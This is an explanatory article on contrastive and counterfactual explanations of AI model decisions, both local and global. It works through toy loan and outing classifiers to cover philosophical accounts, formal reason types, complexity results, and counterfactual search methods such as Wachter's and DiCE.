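# Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations of AI Models: Single Decisions and Whole-Model Behaviour

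## What is a contrastive explanation, and how is it related to a counterfactual one?

A contrastive explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model explains why the model gave one output rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led the model to a different output. Researchers use both to explain decisions such as a refused loan or a medical classification, often without examining the model's internal workings. Philosophers developed most of the vocabulary in the 1980s and 1990s, while debating what people want to know when they ask why something happened.

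A model, in the sense that matters here, is a function: it takes the values of certain features, such as a person's income or the words of a text, and returns an output, such as a class or a score. A toy loan model is enough to show most of what follows. It has two features, income and savings, both in thousands, and it approves an application if

income + 2 × savings ≥ 60.

| Applicant | Income | Savings | Score | Output |
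|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | 5 | 50 | refused |
| Ben | 30 | 5 | 40 | refused |
| Cara | 50 | 2 | 54 | refused |
| Dan | 50 | 5 | 60 | approved |

A model's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its output switches from one class to another. In the loan model, it is the line where the score equals 60, and Dan is on it. A local explanation explains the model's output on one input, such as Ada's refusal. A global explanation explains the model's behaviour over all inputs, or over all inputs of a class, such as everyone it refuses.

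### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts from a famine in India. A peasant there may explain it by the drought, while a World Health Organization official may explain it by the government's failure to stock food. Both correctly name a cause, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. The lack of reserves explains why the famine struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought. Lipton calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative it is contrasted with the foil. Both questions about the famine have the same fact, but the right answer changes with the foil.

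With an AI model, the fact is the output it gave and the foil is some other output. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this with a hiring decision. A candidate was hired partly because she applied, but that doesn't explain why the employer hired her rather than turning her away, since she would have applied in either case. Her degree may explain that, but it doesn't explain why the employer hired her rather than a rival with the same degree.

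In a 1990 paper, Lipton turned the observation into a rule, the Difference Condition. To explain why P rather than Q happened, one has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, meaning the actual course of events in which Q did not happen. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, the syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If Jones had it too, it does not explain the contrast, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

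Lipton rejected two rival accounts, one of them David Lewis's. Lewis had proposed citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. For example, he explained his visit to Monash University in 1979 by Monash's invitation, which would have played no part had he gone to Oxford instead. Lipton replied that if Oxford had invited Lewis too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, but it would plainly no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

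The other rival, which Dennis Temple defended, treats "why P rather than Q?" as "why P and not Q?", so that a full explanation of P, plus the remark that P rules out Q, would answer the question. This fails for Smith and Jones, since Smith's illness did not protect Jones. It also requires too much information, as Miller (2021) shows in *Contrastive explanation* with an imaginary classifier of arthropods. In the classifier's table, a bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but no stinger and two wings. The classifier outputs "Unknown" for any combination not in the table, so the output "Bee" depends on all the features. Someone who knows only the number of wings in an image therefore cannot give the full cause of that output, but can still say that the classifier chose Bee rather than Fly because there were four wings instead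 of two.

### When nobody names the foil

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that drew on more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2018) concludes that people explain an event relative to some other event that did not happen. Most people who ask "why?" do not state this alternative, but according to Miller, listeners usually work it out from language and tone. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the alternative was leaving the door shut, but a poor one if it was turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

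A why-question is likely to have an unstated foil, partly because people tend to ask why when something surprises them. The foil is then the event they expected instead. In other cases, the foil is what normally happens. When a barn burns down, people cite the dropped cigarette and leave out the oxygen, which is also present in all the barns that do not burn.

The claim that every why-question has a foil is open to dispute. Miller's review cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "why not?" questions were common among users of context-aware applications, but their frequency doesn't establish the claim. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, reject it. They think that people often ask a plain "why?" out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world, and that the proper answer is then an unbroken causal chain. On their view, people ask contrastive questions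 when something is unexpected.

On either view, an explanation system has to guess the foil when a user asks only "why this output?" Using "rather than not this output" as the default does not help much, because an answer would then have to give all the causes of the fact, according to an argument by Lipton that Miller reports. The loan model has only two outputs, so the foil for a refusal is clearly approval. The foil is less obvious when a classifier has many classes, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that a person may read an explanation against one foil when it holds only against another.

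### One case or two

"Why P rather than Q?" is about one case, in which P happened and Q did not. People also ask "Why P here but Q there?", which is about two cases that both happened. Miller calls the first a counterfactual question and the second a bi-factual question, and calls Q in the second a surrogate because it actually happened. The term "counterfactual question" is a little confusing, because the answer to one is a contrastive explanation. The distinction is still useful, as Ada's refusal shows.

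Suppose Ada asks why the model refused her rather than approving her. Her score is 50, and approval takes 60. She would have reached 60 with an income of 50, with savings of 10, or with an income of 44 and savings of 8. Her income and savings together left her 10 points short, and nothing in her question favours one over the other, so citing only one is a choice made by whoever gives the explanation.

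Why did the model refuse Ada but approve Dan? The answer is income alone, because Ada earns 40 and Dan earns 50, while their savings are the same. More savings would also have got Ada her loan, but that doesn't explain why the model treated her differently from Dan. If Ada were compared instead with an approved applicant who earns 40 and has savings of 10, the answer would be savings alone. Savings are also the answer when Cara is compared with Dan, because they earn the same but she has savings of 2 and he has 5.

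Lipton offers a reason why the second case makes the question so much sharper. He concedes that the Difference Condition works smoothly only when there are two actual instances to compare. With only one, we have to ask how things would have had to be different earlier for the outcome to be different, and there are usually too many possibilities for a definite answer. A specific foil narrows them. For example, it is easier to say what would have been different if a runner had lost to Christie than if he had simply not won. A comparison case narrows them further, because everything the two cases share stays fixed. When we compare Ada with Dan, we ask what would have had to change about Ada while her savings stayed at 5.

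The comparison has to be well chosen, though. If Ada is compared with an approved applicant who has an income of 60 and savings of 10, she falls short on both features, and matching that applicant on either one would have been enough for approval. Lipton lists the problem of several simultaneous differences among the questions his account leaves unanswered. He also thought that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, and at least some practitioners seem to agree. Miller cites a study by Wang and colleagues of clinicians using AI-driven diagnosis in intensive care, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. In 2021, Miller knew of no work in explainable AI that addressed such questions about two cases.

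His own contribution is to define the answers formally, using structural causal models, in which each variable gets its value from a function of other variables. A trained classifier fits this scheme even if it has learned only correlations. For example, having eight legs helps make the classifier output "Spider", so it counts as a cause of the output, even though an animal is a spider because of its genes. The explanation describes the model and may be wrong about real spiders.

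For a question about one case, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables. One half gives the actual values, which form part of a cause of the fact. The other half gives values that would form part of a cause of the foil in some situation the model allows. No variable may have the same value in both halves (the Difference Condition), and the pair must be as large as these requirements allow. For a question about two cases, the other half comes from an input the model actually received, not a hypothetical one. In the Bee and Fly example, both kinds of question give the same differences, a stinger versus none and four wings versus two. To count as an explanation, not just a cause, the pair must also contain something the person asking did not already know.

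It is less clear whether the Difference Condition is enough by itself. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) applies it to description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts about classes of things. Translated literally, the condition collects the statements that belong either to the justification of the fact or to the assumptions that would yield the foil, but not to both. This list may still not explain the difference, according to the paper, which therefore proposes further requirements on how the condition treats what the fact and foil share and how they differ.

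### Where the counterfactual comes in

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for two different things, which Miller's review distinguishes. One is an alternative to the outcome, called the foil. The other is an alternative to the cause, used to consider what would have happened if the cause had been different. In Ada's case the foil is "approved", whereas a counterfactual is an altered input on which the model gives a different output, such as an applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 5. A counterfactual explanation states the change that leads from Ada to that applicant: "If your income had been 50, the model would have approved you."

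*A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* (Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by purpose, with contrastive explanations justifying why the output is not different and counterfactual ones showing how it could be changed. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes counterfactual explanations as stating which past events would have brought the foil about. Both descriptions fit the loan model well enough, but they don't make clear that an explanation is contrastive because of the question it answers, and counterfactual because of its form, an "if" followed by a different output.

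An explanation can be both contrastive and counterfactual. For example, "The model refused you rather than approving you because your income is 40; at 50 it would have approved you" answers a contrastive question and contains a counterfactual. But some contrastive explanations are not counterfactual. The comparison of Ada with Dan uses two real inputs and their real outputs, and need not include a hypothetical case.

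"Four wings instead of two" is a good answer to why the arthropod classifier chose Bee rather than Fly, but the corresponding counterfactual, "with two wings it would have been a fly", is false. An animal with two wings and a stinger is not in the table, so the classifier would output "Unknown". The stinger would also have to change for the output to be "Fly". Miller proves that substituting all the contrasting values together produces the foil, so a complete contrastive cause supplies a counterfactual, but an answer that cites only part of that cause may not.

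A counterfactual explanation can also be true without answering a contrastive question. "If it had seven legs, the classifier would not have called it a bee" is true, since seven legs lead to "Unknown". But it does not answer "why a bee rather than a fly?", because bees and flies both have six legs. This difference does not appear in a model with only two outputs, such as "approve" and "refuse", because any change that prevents a refusal also produces an approval.

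Miller complained in 2021 that most work on why-not questions supplied counterfactuals without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. He allowed that the omission might be trivial from an algorithmic point of view, but he worried about its effect on the people who read the explanations. He left it to human-factors research to measure that effect.

### Feature attribution

A third kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a model that adds up its inputs, one simple way to get these numbers is to read them off the formula. Income supplies 40 of Ada's 50 points and savings supply 10. Income contributes far more, but this does not explain why the model refused her, because both numbers count towards approval. The ranking is also no guide to what she should change, because another thousand in savings would add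 two points to her score and another thousand in income only one.

The same mismatch arises with a photograph of a crow. Miller points out that a good attribution would highlight the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour, which are all part of the model's representation of a crow. But someone who asks why the output was "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird, and magpies share most of the highlighted features. The useful answer is that the bird in the photograph lacks a magpie's white colouring.

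Attribution can answer a contrastive question if it measures contributions from a suitable starting point. Subtracting Dan's points from Ada's for each feature gives −10 for income and 0 for savings, which explains why the model refused her but approved him. Jacovi and colleagues use a comparable method for a single text with two possible labels. They calculate the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil, remove a feature from the model's internal representation of the text, and measure how far that share falls.

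They tried this on a language model that they had trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Earlier research had found that such models tend to answer "follows" when all the content words of the second sentence also occur in the first. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect of this word overlap was 0.433 on choosing "follows" rather than "neutral", but 0.006 on choosing "follows" rather than "contradicts". An attribution without a foil would have given overlap a single score, which would not have shown that overlap did almost nothing to separate "follows" from "contradicts".

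## What changes when the question is about the whole model instead of one decision?

Ada wants to know about one refusal. The bank that runs the loan model, or a regulator, is more likely to ask why the model refuses people in general. An answer to that question is called global, but researchers use the word for several kinds of statement, some stronger than others.

The most demanding kind is a statement that is true of every input in a class. For example, if neither income nor savings can be negative, an income of 60 is enough for approval whatever the savings, so everyone the loan model refuses has an income below 60.

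A summary of a population can have exceptions. "Another 10 of income would turn a refusal into an approval" holds for Ada and Cara, but not for Ben, whose score would rise only from 40 to 50. The coverage of this change, meaning the share of inputs whose output it alters, is two out of three.

A group-wise explanation is about a subgroup. For example, "Refused applicants with savings of at least 5 would be approved with an income of 50" is true of everyone it describes, including Ada and Ben. It doesn't apply to Cara, who has savings of 2 and would need an income of 56.

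People also use "global" for an aggregate of many local explanations. Suppose the bank looks for the smallest change to a single feature that would get each of the three refused applicants approved. Ada needs 5 more in savings, Ben 10 and Cara 3, so the bank might report that savings are the feature to change in every case. That count is correct, but more income would also have worked for all three. If the bank had treated a thousand in savings as three times as hard to find as a thousand in income, the smallest change would have been to income each time.

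Software documentation tends to use "global" loosely. Alibi's *Introduction*, which documents a library of explanation methods, describes global insights as covering a model's behaviour "over a range of inputs", which would include all of the above. Alibi classes its four methods for finding a minimal change to the input as local. But even a local method can produce a statement about other inputs. In one of Alibi's examples, a rule built to explain the classification of a single wine has four conditions, such as an alcohol content of at most 11, and applies to about 3% of the input space.

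*Why this and not that?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of global explanation. A conditional explanation explains the output for any input that satisfies it, while a categorical one explains the whole classifier. For example, "An income of 60 or more leads to approval" is conditional because it doesn't cover anyone with a lower income, while the loan model's formula is categorical. The paper also defines a categorical form of contrast, which describes essentially all the differences between two classifiers.

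### Five kinds of reason

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, take the strict sense of "global" and work out how it differs from the local one. Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It has nine possible inputs:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
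| **Hot** | beach | beach | beach |
| **Mild** | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| **Freezing** | cinema | cinema | mountain |

In this framework, an explanation is a set of feature values, such as {hot} or {mild, climbing}. A necessary reason is a set of values the input has, and removing them guarantees a different output, as in "If it were not hot, the decision would have been different." A sufficient reason is a set of values whose presence yields a different output, as in "If it were mild, the decision would have been different."

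A global necessary reason for a class is a non-empty set of values shared by every input in the class. The set {hot} is one for beach, since the classifier never predicts beach for a mild or freezing day. Mountain has none, because its two inputs, (mild, climbing) and (freezing, skiing), have no value in common. Cinema has none either, because its four inputs include two temperatures and all three activities.

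The mountain inputs still have a pattern. For example, none of them is hot. But "not hot" is not a value of the temperature feature, so it cannot be a necessary reason in this framework. If explanations could contain "or", mountain would have the necessary condition "mild and climbing, or freezing and skiing", but this only restates when the classifier chooses mountain. Whether a class has a global reason therefore depends partly on the language used to state it. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) works out how hard such reasons are to compute for several families of classifiers and leaves more expressive languages to future work.

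A local necessary reason, which Amgoud and Cooper call sceptical, is a set of values in one input such that changing all of them, and nothing else, always changes the output, whatever the new values are. For (mild, climbing), which leads to mountain, {mild} qualifies because the other two temperatures lead to beach and cinema. {Climbing} also qualifies because both other activities lead to cinema. {Mild, climbing} does not, because changing both values could give (freezing, skiing), which also leads to mountain. The input (freezing, reading) has no such reason, because the output stays at cinema if freezing changes to mild, if reading changes to climbing, or if both change to give (mild, skiing).

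A global sufficient reason against a class is a set of values that no input of the class contains. {Mild} and {freezing} are both reasons against beach, {hot} and {reading} against mountain, and {hot} against cinema. Any complete input from another class also counts, so (mild, climbing) is a global sufficient reason against cinema. It describes only one of the nine inputs, but it is still global because the definition does not depend on a starting input.

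The remaining two types are local. A sceptical sufficient reason is a global sufficient reason made up entirely of values that the input lacks. For example, {hot} is a sceptical sufficient reason for (freezing, reading). A credulous sufficient reason only needs to work for this input, with all its other values left as they are. {Skiing} is credulous for (freezing, reading), because (freezing, skiing) leads to the mountain. It is not sceptical, because (mild, skiing) still leads to the cinema.

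The table gives all the reasons for three of the inputs.

| Type of reason | (hot, climbing): beach | (mild, climbing): mountain | (freezing, reading): cinema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | hot | none | none |
| Local necessary | hot; hot with climbing | mild; climbing | none |
| Global sufficient | mild; freezing; 6 complete inputs | hot; reading; 7 complete inputs | hot; 5 complete inputs |
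| Sceptical sufficient | mild; freezing; 4 pairs | hot; reading; 3 pairs | hot; 3 pairs |
| Credulous sufficient | mild; freezing; 4 pairs | hot; freezing; reading; skiing; 3 pairs | hot; skiing; 3 pairs |

All five types concern a change to any other output, not to a chosen foil. For (freezing, reading), which the classifier assigns to the cinema, {Hot} has the stronger guarantee of changing the output, but it leads to the beach. If someone asks why the classifier chose the cinema rather than the mountain, {skiing} is a better answer, even though it is only credulous and so has a weaker guarantee.

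Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods for finding counterfactuals produce credulous reasons. These methods search for a nearby input with a different output and report how it differs from the original. They measure distance in different ways, but the result fits the definition of a credulous reason whichever distance they use. "If your income had been 50, the model would have approved you" is true for Ada because she has savings of 5. Cara has an income of 50 and the model refused her, so the explanation given to Ada is not a rule for other applicants.

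Amgoud and Cooper think that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better than sufficient ones because they are shorter and fewer. For example, Beach has one global necessary reason, while eight global sufficient reasons count against it. They base this preference on earlier findings that people prefer short explanations, and did not test the five types on anyone.

### Why one answer for a whole class may not exist

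One might want an explainer, meaning any method that produces explanations, to do four things:

- always give an answer
- never give an empty answer
- give the same answer for every input of a class
- build the answer from values that the input has.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explainer can do all four for every classifier. In the mountain class, for example, an answer for (mild, climbing) must use mild, climbing or both, while one for (freezing, skiing) must use freezing, skiing or both. No non-empty answer fits both, so the explainer has to give different answers or fail to give one.

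The same thing happens in any class that contains two inputs with no value in common. Ben and Cara, for example, were both refused, but their incomes are 30 and 50 and their savings are 5 and 2. Both incomes are below 60, so dividing a feature into ranges can sometimes give such inputs a common value.

Using only values that the input lacks does not solve the problem either. For example, a model with two switches might output 1 when both are on or both are off. Every possible switch value appears in one of the two inputs with output 1, so no value is new to both, and an answer common to both would have to be empty.

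The five types of reason lack different properties. Global necessary reasons are the same for the whole class and come from the input, but some classes have none. Global sufficient reasons always exist and are the same for the whole class, but they include values that the input lacks. Credulous reasons also always exist, but they vary from input to input. Amgoud and Cooper list seven sets of conflicting properties. They also prove that an explainer exists for every combination of properties that is not ruled out by these conflicts or by the logical links between the properties.

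### How "why" and "why not" explanations determine each other

Sceptical reasons go beyond a single altered input. Another way to do this is to collect all the local explanations of one output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, found that these explanations have a precise structure. They define a "why" explanation as a minimal set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A "why not" explanation is a minimal set of features that could produce a different output if they changed and the others did not. "Minimal" means that no feature can be dropped.

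Many researchers call a "why" explanation a "sufficient reason" because it is sufficient for the present output, but Amgoud and Cooper use the term for a reason that is sufficient for a different output.

Ada has two "why not" explanations, {income} and {savings}, because a large enough rise in either would get her approved. Her only "why" explanation is {income, savings}, because if just one were fixed, the other could still rise enough to get her approved. For an applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 35, either feature alone secures approval, so {income} and {savings} are each a "why" explanation. A refusal would require changing both, so the only "why not" explanation is {income, savings}.

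A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Ignatiev and colleagues prove the general rule that the "why" explanations of an output are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its "why not" explanations, and vice versa.

Every "why" set must share at least one feature with every "why not" set. If two such sets had no feature in common, someone could change the output by changing only the features in the "why not" set. But the features in the "why" set would be unchanged, which guarantees the same output, so this is a contradiction. Conversely, if a set overlaps every "why not" set, nobody can change the output without changing a feature in that set, so keeping those features unchanged keeps the output the same.

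The paper's example is a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a book. The person skips long books and reads short ones that start a new thread. They read a short book that follows up an earlier thread only if the author is known. The fourth feature, the person's reading location, makes no difference. The tree predicts that the person will read a short book by a known author that starts a new thread. The "why not" explanations for this prediction are {length}, since the person skips long books, and {thread, author}, since they would skip a short follow-up by an unknown author. The two "why" explanations are the minimal hitting sets of these "why not" explanations, {length, thread} and {length, author}.

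The paper gives {length, thread} as the only "why" explanation, which seems to be a slip. If it were, the duality would make {thread} alone a "why not" explanation, but the person would still read a short follow-up by a known author.

The duality holds only when the question is "why not anything else?" For (freezing, reading) in the outing example, {temperature} is the only minimal set of features whose change could lead to the beach. Its minimal hitting set is also {temperature}, but a freezing day does not guarantee the cinema, because the classifier predicts the mountain for a skier. Ignatiev and colleagues describe how to compute an explanation for a chosen foil, but they don't claim that the duality holds in that case.

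A "why not" explanation also guarantees less than a necessary reason does. {Temperature} is a "why not" explanation for (freezing, reading) because a hot day would change the output, even though a mild day would not. Amgoud and Cooper object that such an explanation is useless to a person because it leaves out which new value would change the output. This criticism of the bare list of features is fair, but the search that finds the list also finds an altered input that could be included with it. The problem disappears when every feature has only two values, because each feature can then change in only one way.

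Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add the missing guarantee by stating both what to change and which values have to stay fixed. They use a model with three yes/no features that outputs 1 if the first two are both 1, or if the third is 1. On the input (1, 0, 0), it outputs 0. Changing the second feature to 1 makes the output 1 whatever the third feature is, provided that the first stays at 1. This explanation covers a region of inputs, so it is stronger than an ordinary counterfactual, but it still doesn't describe the whole model. In their experiments, these explanations generally required no more feature changes than those from popular methods that return a single altered input.

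*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes a similar duality for whole classes. It relates global "why" explanations, which are sets of values that guarantee a class, to counterexamples, which guarantee some other class. Every global "why" explanation conflicts with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature. In the outing example, {mild, climbing} guarantees mountain. It conflicts on temperature with {hot} and on activity with {mild, skiing}, which both guarantee something else. Counterexamples look much like the global sufficient reasons that Amgoud and Cooper describe as a previously unrecognised type.

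A single decision can have many local explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues listed all of them for models made of many small decision trees, trained on six public datasets. On the Lending dataset, an input had on average 1.8 "why" explanations and 2.0 "why not" explanations. On the German dataset, the averages were 59.2 and 66.8. A person who receives one explanation may therefore be seeing one of dozens that are equally correct.

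Listing them all can reveal things that one explanation would not. In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real image of a 6, they mapped every pixel that could change the output on its own, and many of these were at the edge of the image. The generated digits often had a few grey pixels there and the real ones rarely did, so the model had apparently learned to use this defect to tell them apart.

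### Which explanations are harder to compute

A credulous reason is easy to check by substituting the new values into the input, running the model and seeing whether the output changes. Amgoud and Cooper show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the number of features.

Checking a global reason is much harder because it is a claim about every input. With 30 yes/no features, there are over a billion possible inputs. A single counterexample can refute the claim that one value is necessary for a class, but confirming it requires ruling out any counterexample among the half of those inputs that lack the value.

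Amgoud and Cooper prove that this task is co-NP-complete when the model is a Boolean formula, which combines yes/no features with "and", "or" and "not". In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check, such as a counterexample. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No known method solves them efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

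Their proof starts from a known co-NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a formula is true for all values of its variables. For any such formula, they build a model that outputs 1 if the input makes the formula true and an extra switch is on, and 0 otherwise. "The switch is off" is a global necessary reason for the output 0 exactly when the model outputs 1 for every input with the switch on, which means the formula is always true. A quick way to check this explanation would therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

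Checking a local explanation can be as hard as checking a global one. A sceptical sufficient reason is local, but checking it is also co-NP-complete because it too makes a claim about every input that contains certain values. Checking a local necessary reason is quick if all features have two values, but it becomes co-NP-complete when they can have more, because there are then many ways to change the same features.

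Finding a reason, as opposed to checking one, can be hard even for credulous reasons, because a formula may give a different output on only one of a billion inputs. This is a worst-case result. A bank will usually have approved applicants on record, and any of them provides a credulous reason for Ada, although not necessarily one that is close to her. A sceptical sufficient reason is quick to find if all features have two values. One reverses every feature and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the whole list of reversed values is a reason, although it explains little because it changes everything about the person. If it does not, no such reason exists.

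The kind of model being explained also matters. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares local and global versions of five tasks for decision trees, linear models and neural networks. Most of the tasks involve sets of features that fix the output. In the local version, the set must fix the output for one input, as a "why" explanation does, while in the global version the same set must fix the output for every input, whatever values its features have. For the book model, the smallest set that meets the global requirement is {length, thread, author}.

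| Task | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features fixes the output | equal | global harder | equal |
| Find the smallest such set | global easier | global harder | global easier |
| Decide whether a feature is redundant | global easier | equal | global easier |
| Decide whether a feature is necessary | equal | equal | global harder |
| Count how often the output stays the same when only the set is fixed | equal | equal | equal |

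In a linear model, each feature of a single input makes a known contribution to the score, so it is easy to pick out the features that guarantee the output. Answering the same question about the whole model requires knowing whether any combination of values would bring the score close enough to the threshold for the remaining features to push it across. This resembles the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is hard in general.

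More surprisingly, for decision trees and neural networks, the smallest set is easier to find for all inputs at once than for a single input. This is because a single input can have exponentially many minimal sets, while a model has only one minimal set that works for all inputs. To see why there is only one, suppose two sets of features each fix the output on every input. Take any two inputs that agree on the features common to both sets. A third input can then match the first input on one set and the second input on the other. It must have the same output as each of them, so the common features are enough to fix the output. A simple procedure therefore finds the smallest set by starting with all the features and dropping each one that is not needed, in any order. For a single input, the order can change which set the procedure ends with and how large it is.

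This argument assumes that any combination of feature values is possible. If a dataset recorded income in both dollars and cents, either column would do, and there would be two minimal sets with nothing in common. The difficulty of the global search also depends on the type of model. For decision trees, it takes polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For neural networks, it is co-NP-complete, although the local search is believed to be even harder.

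### Accepting exceptions

A global explanation with no exceptions can be too large to be much use. A set of features that fixes the output for every input has to include any feature that affects the output for even one input, so it often contains nearly all the features. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax this requirement. They fix a set of features at an input's values, draw the rest at random and measure the probability that the output stays the same. They average this probability over all inputs and require the average to be above a threshold.

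Taking an average also makes the search easier. For a single input, fixing one more feature can lower the probability. For example, Cara's income of 50 is fairly high, so fixing it may make her refusal less likely than leaving it random. But the average over all inputs never falls when the set gets larger, so one can remove features one at a time until removing any other would take the average below the threshold. When a fixed dataset is used in place of the population, this takes polynomial time for any model whose outputs can be computed efficiently, including a neural network. The corresponding local task is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist.

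However, an average can hide differences between inputs. An average of 0.9 could mean a guarantee of 0.9 for every input, or a guarantee close to 1 for nine tenths of the inputs and close to 0 for the rest.

Practical methods for explaining whole models also allow exceptions. AReS and GLOBE-CE, for example, look for changes that work for many people at once, even if coverage is below 100%. This can be attractive because a change that works for everyone may be larger than some people need. In the loan model, "an income of 60" is a global sufficient reason against refusal, so it works for every applicant, but Ada needs an income of only 50 and Cara one of 56. A less demanding rule would be closer to what they need, but it would fail for some other applicants.

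The rules these methods produce are therefore not global reasons in Amgoud and Cooper's sense, even if they cover a whole dataset. For example, another 20 of income would be enough to get Ada, Ben and Cara approved, the only applicants the model refused in the table, but not a new applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 5.

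## How is a counterfactual found for a single decision?

The loan model is simple enough that a person can find a counterfactual with pencil and paper. A neural network with thousands of internal weights is too complicated for that, so a program has to search for an input that is close to the original and gets the desired output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) described the search that many later methods extend in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

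### The basic search

Training a model usually means adjusting its weights until its outputs match known answers. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. They look for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the desired output. The first term is the prediction error, which is zero when the model gives exactly the desired output. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much the error counts compared with the distance. Someone has to choose y′ before the search starts, so the foil is always explicit.

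If λ is too small, the search stops short of the desired output. For example, let f be Ada's score, let the target be 60, and let the distance be the sum of the squared changes in income and savings. With λ = 1, the minimum is at an income of 41.7 and savings of 8.3, which gives a score of 58.3, so the model would still refuse her. With λ = 10, the score is 59.8. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target. In Ada's case the score gets closer to 60 but never reaches it, so the bank would have to aim slightly higher, say at 61.

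The program searches for the minimum using gradient descent. It calculates how a tiny change in each feature would affect the quantity it is minimising, takes a small step in the direction that reduces that quantity most, and repeats. With a complicated model, the search can end at a point that is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result.

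### How the distance decides the answer

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output as claimed, and its proximity is how close it is to the original input. Infinitely many valid counterfactuals exist for Ada, and the choice of distance measure determines which one she is given.

| Distance | Nearest counterfactual | What Ada hears |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the changes | income 40, savings 10 | save 5 more |
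| Straight line (Euclidean) | income 42, savings 9 | earn 2 more and save 4 more |
| Total of the changes, each divided by how much that feature varies, if income varies more than twice as much as savings | income 50, savings 5 | earn 10 more |

Measuring distance by adding up the changes favours changing savings, because savings count double in the score. Euclidean distance favours spreading the change over both features, so the second counterfactual, at about 4.5 from Ada, is closer than the savings-only one, at 5.

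Wachter and colleagues suggest the last distance in the table as a sensible first choice. They measure how much a feature varies by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of how far each person's value is from the feature's median. Suppose the MAD is 12 for income and 4 for savings. Then 10 more in income counts as 10/12, or 0.83, while 5 more in savings counts as 5/4, or 1.25, so the search changes income.

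The MAD is less sensitive to a few extreme values than the standard deviation, and adding up absolute changes tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features. But the MAD is zero for any feature on which more than half of the people have the same value, as with savings among the four loan applicants, and dividing by zero would fail. The MAD is also only a rough guide to how hard a feature is to change. Incomes may vary a lot because people have different jobs, which doesn't make it easy for Ada to earn more.

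Wachter and colleagues showed the effect of the distance with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school admission test score. They looked for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. One black student, with a GPA of 3.3 and a test score of 28, had a below-average predicted grade.

| Distance | GPA | Test score | Race |
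|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared Euclidean, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Total of the changes, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Without scaling, the search mostly changed the GPA, because GPAs span a much smaller range of numbers than test scores. For another student, it produced a GPA of −1.6. A separate problem was that the search treated race as an ordinary number and set it to values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data code it as 0 or 1. To get the results in the table, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual.

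### Several answers instead of one

Ada may be unable to save 5 more but able to earn 10 more. If she hears only about savings, she won't know she has another option. Wachter and colleagues suggested running the search from different starting points and offering the different minima it finds, but their formula doesn't require these to differ by more than a little.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, made variety part of the search. Their method, DiCE, looks for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and minimises

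average prediction error + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

To measure diversity, DiCE calculates the similarity of every pair of counterfactuals as 1/(1 + the distance between them). It puts these numbers in a square table and takes the table's determinant, a number that is zero when two rows are identical. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

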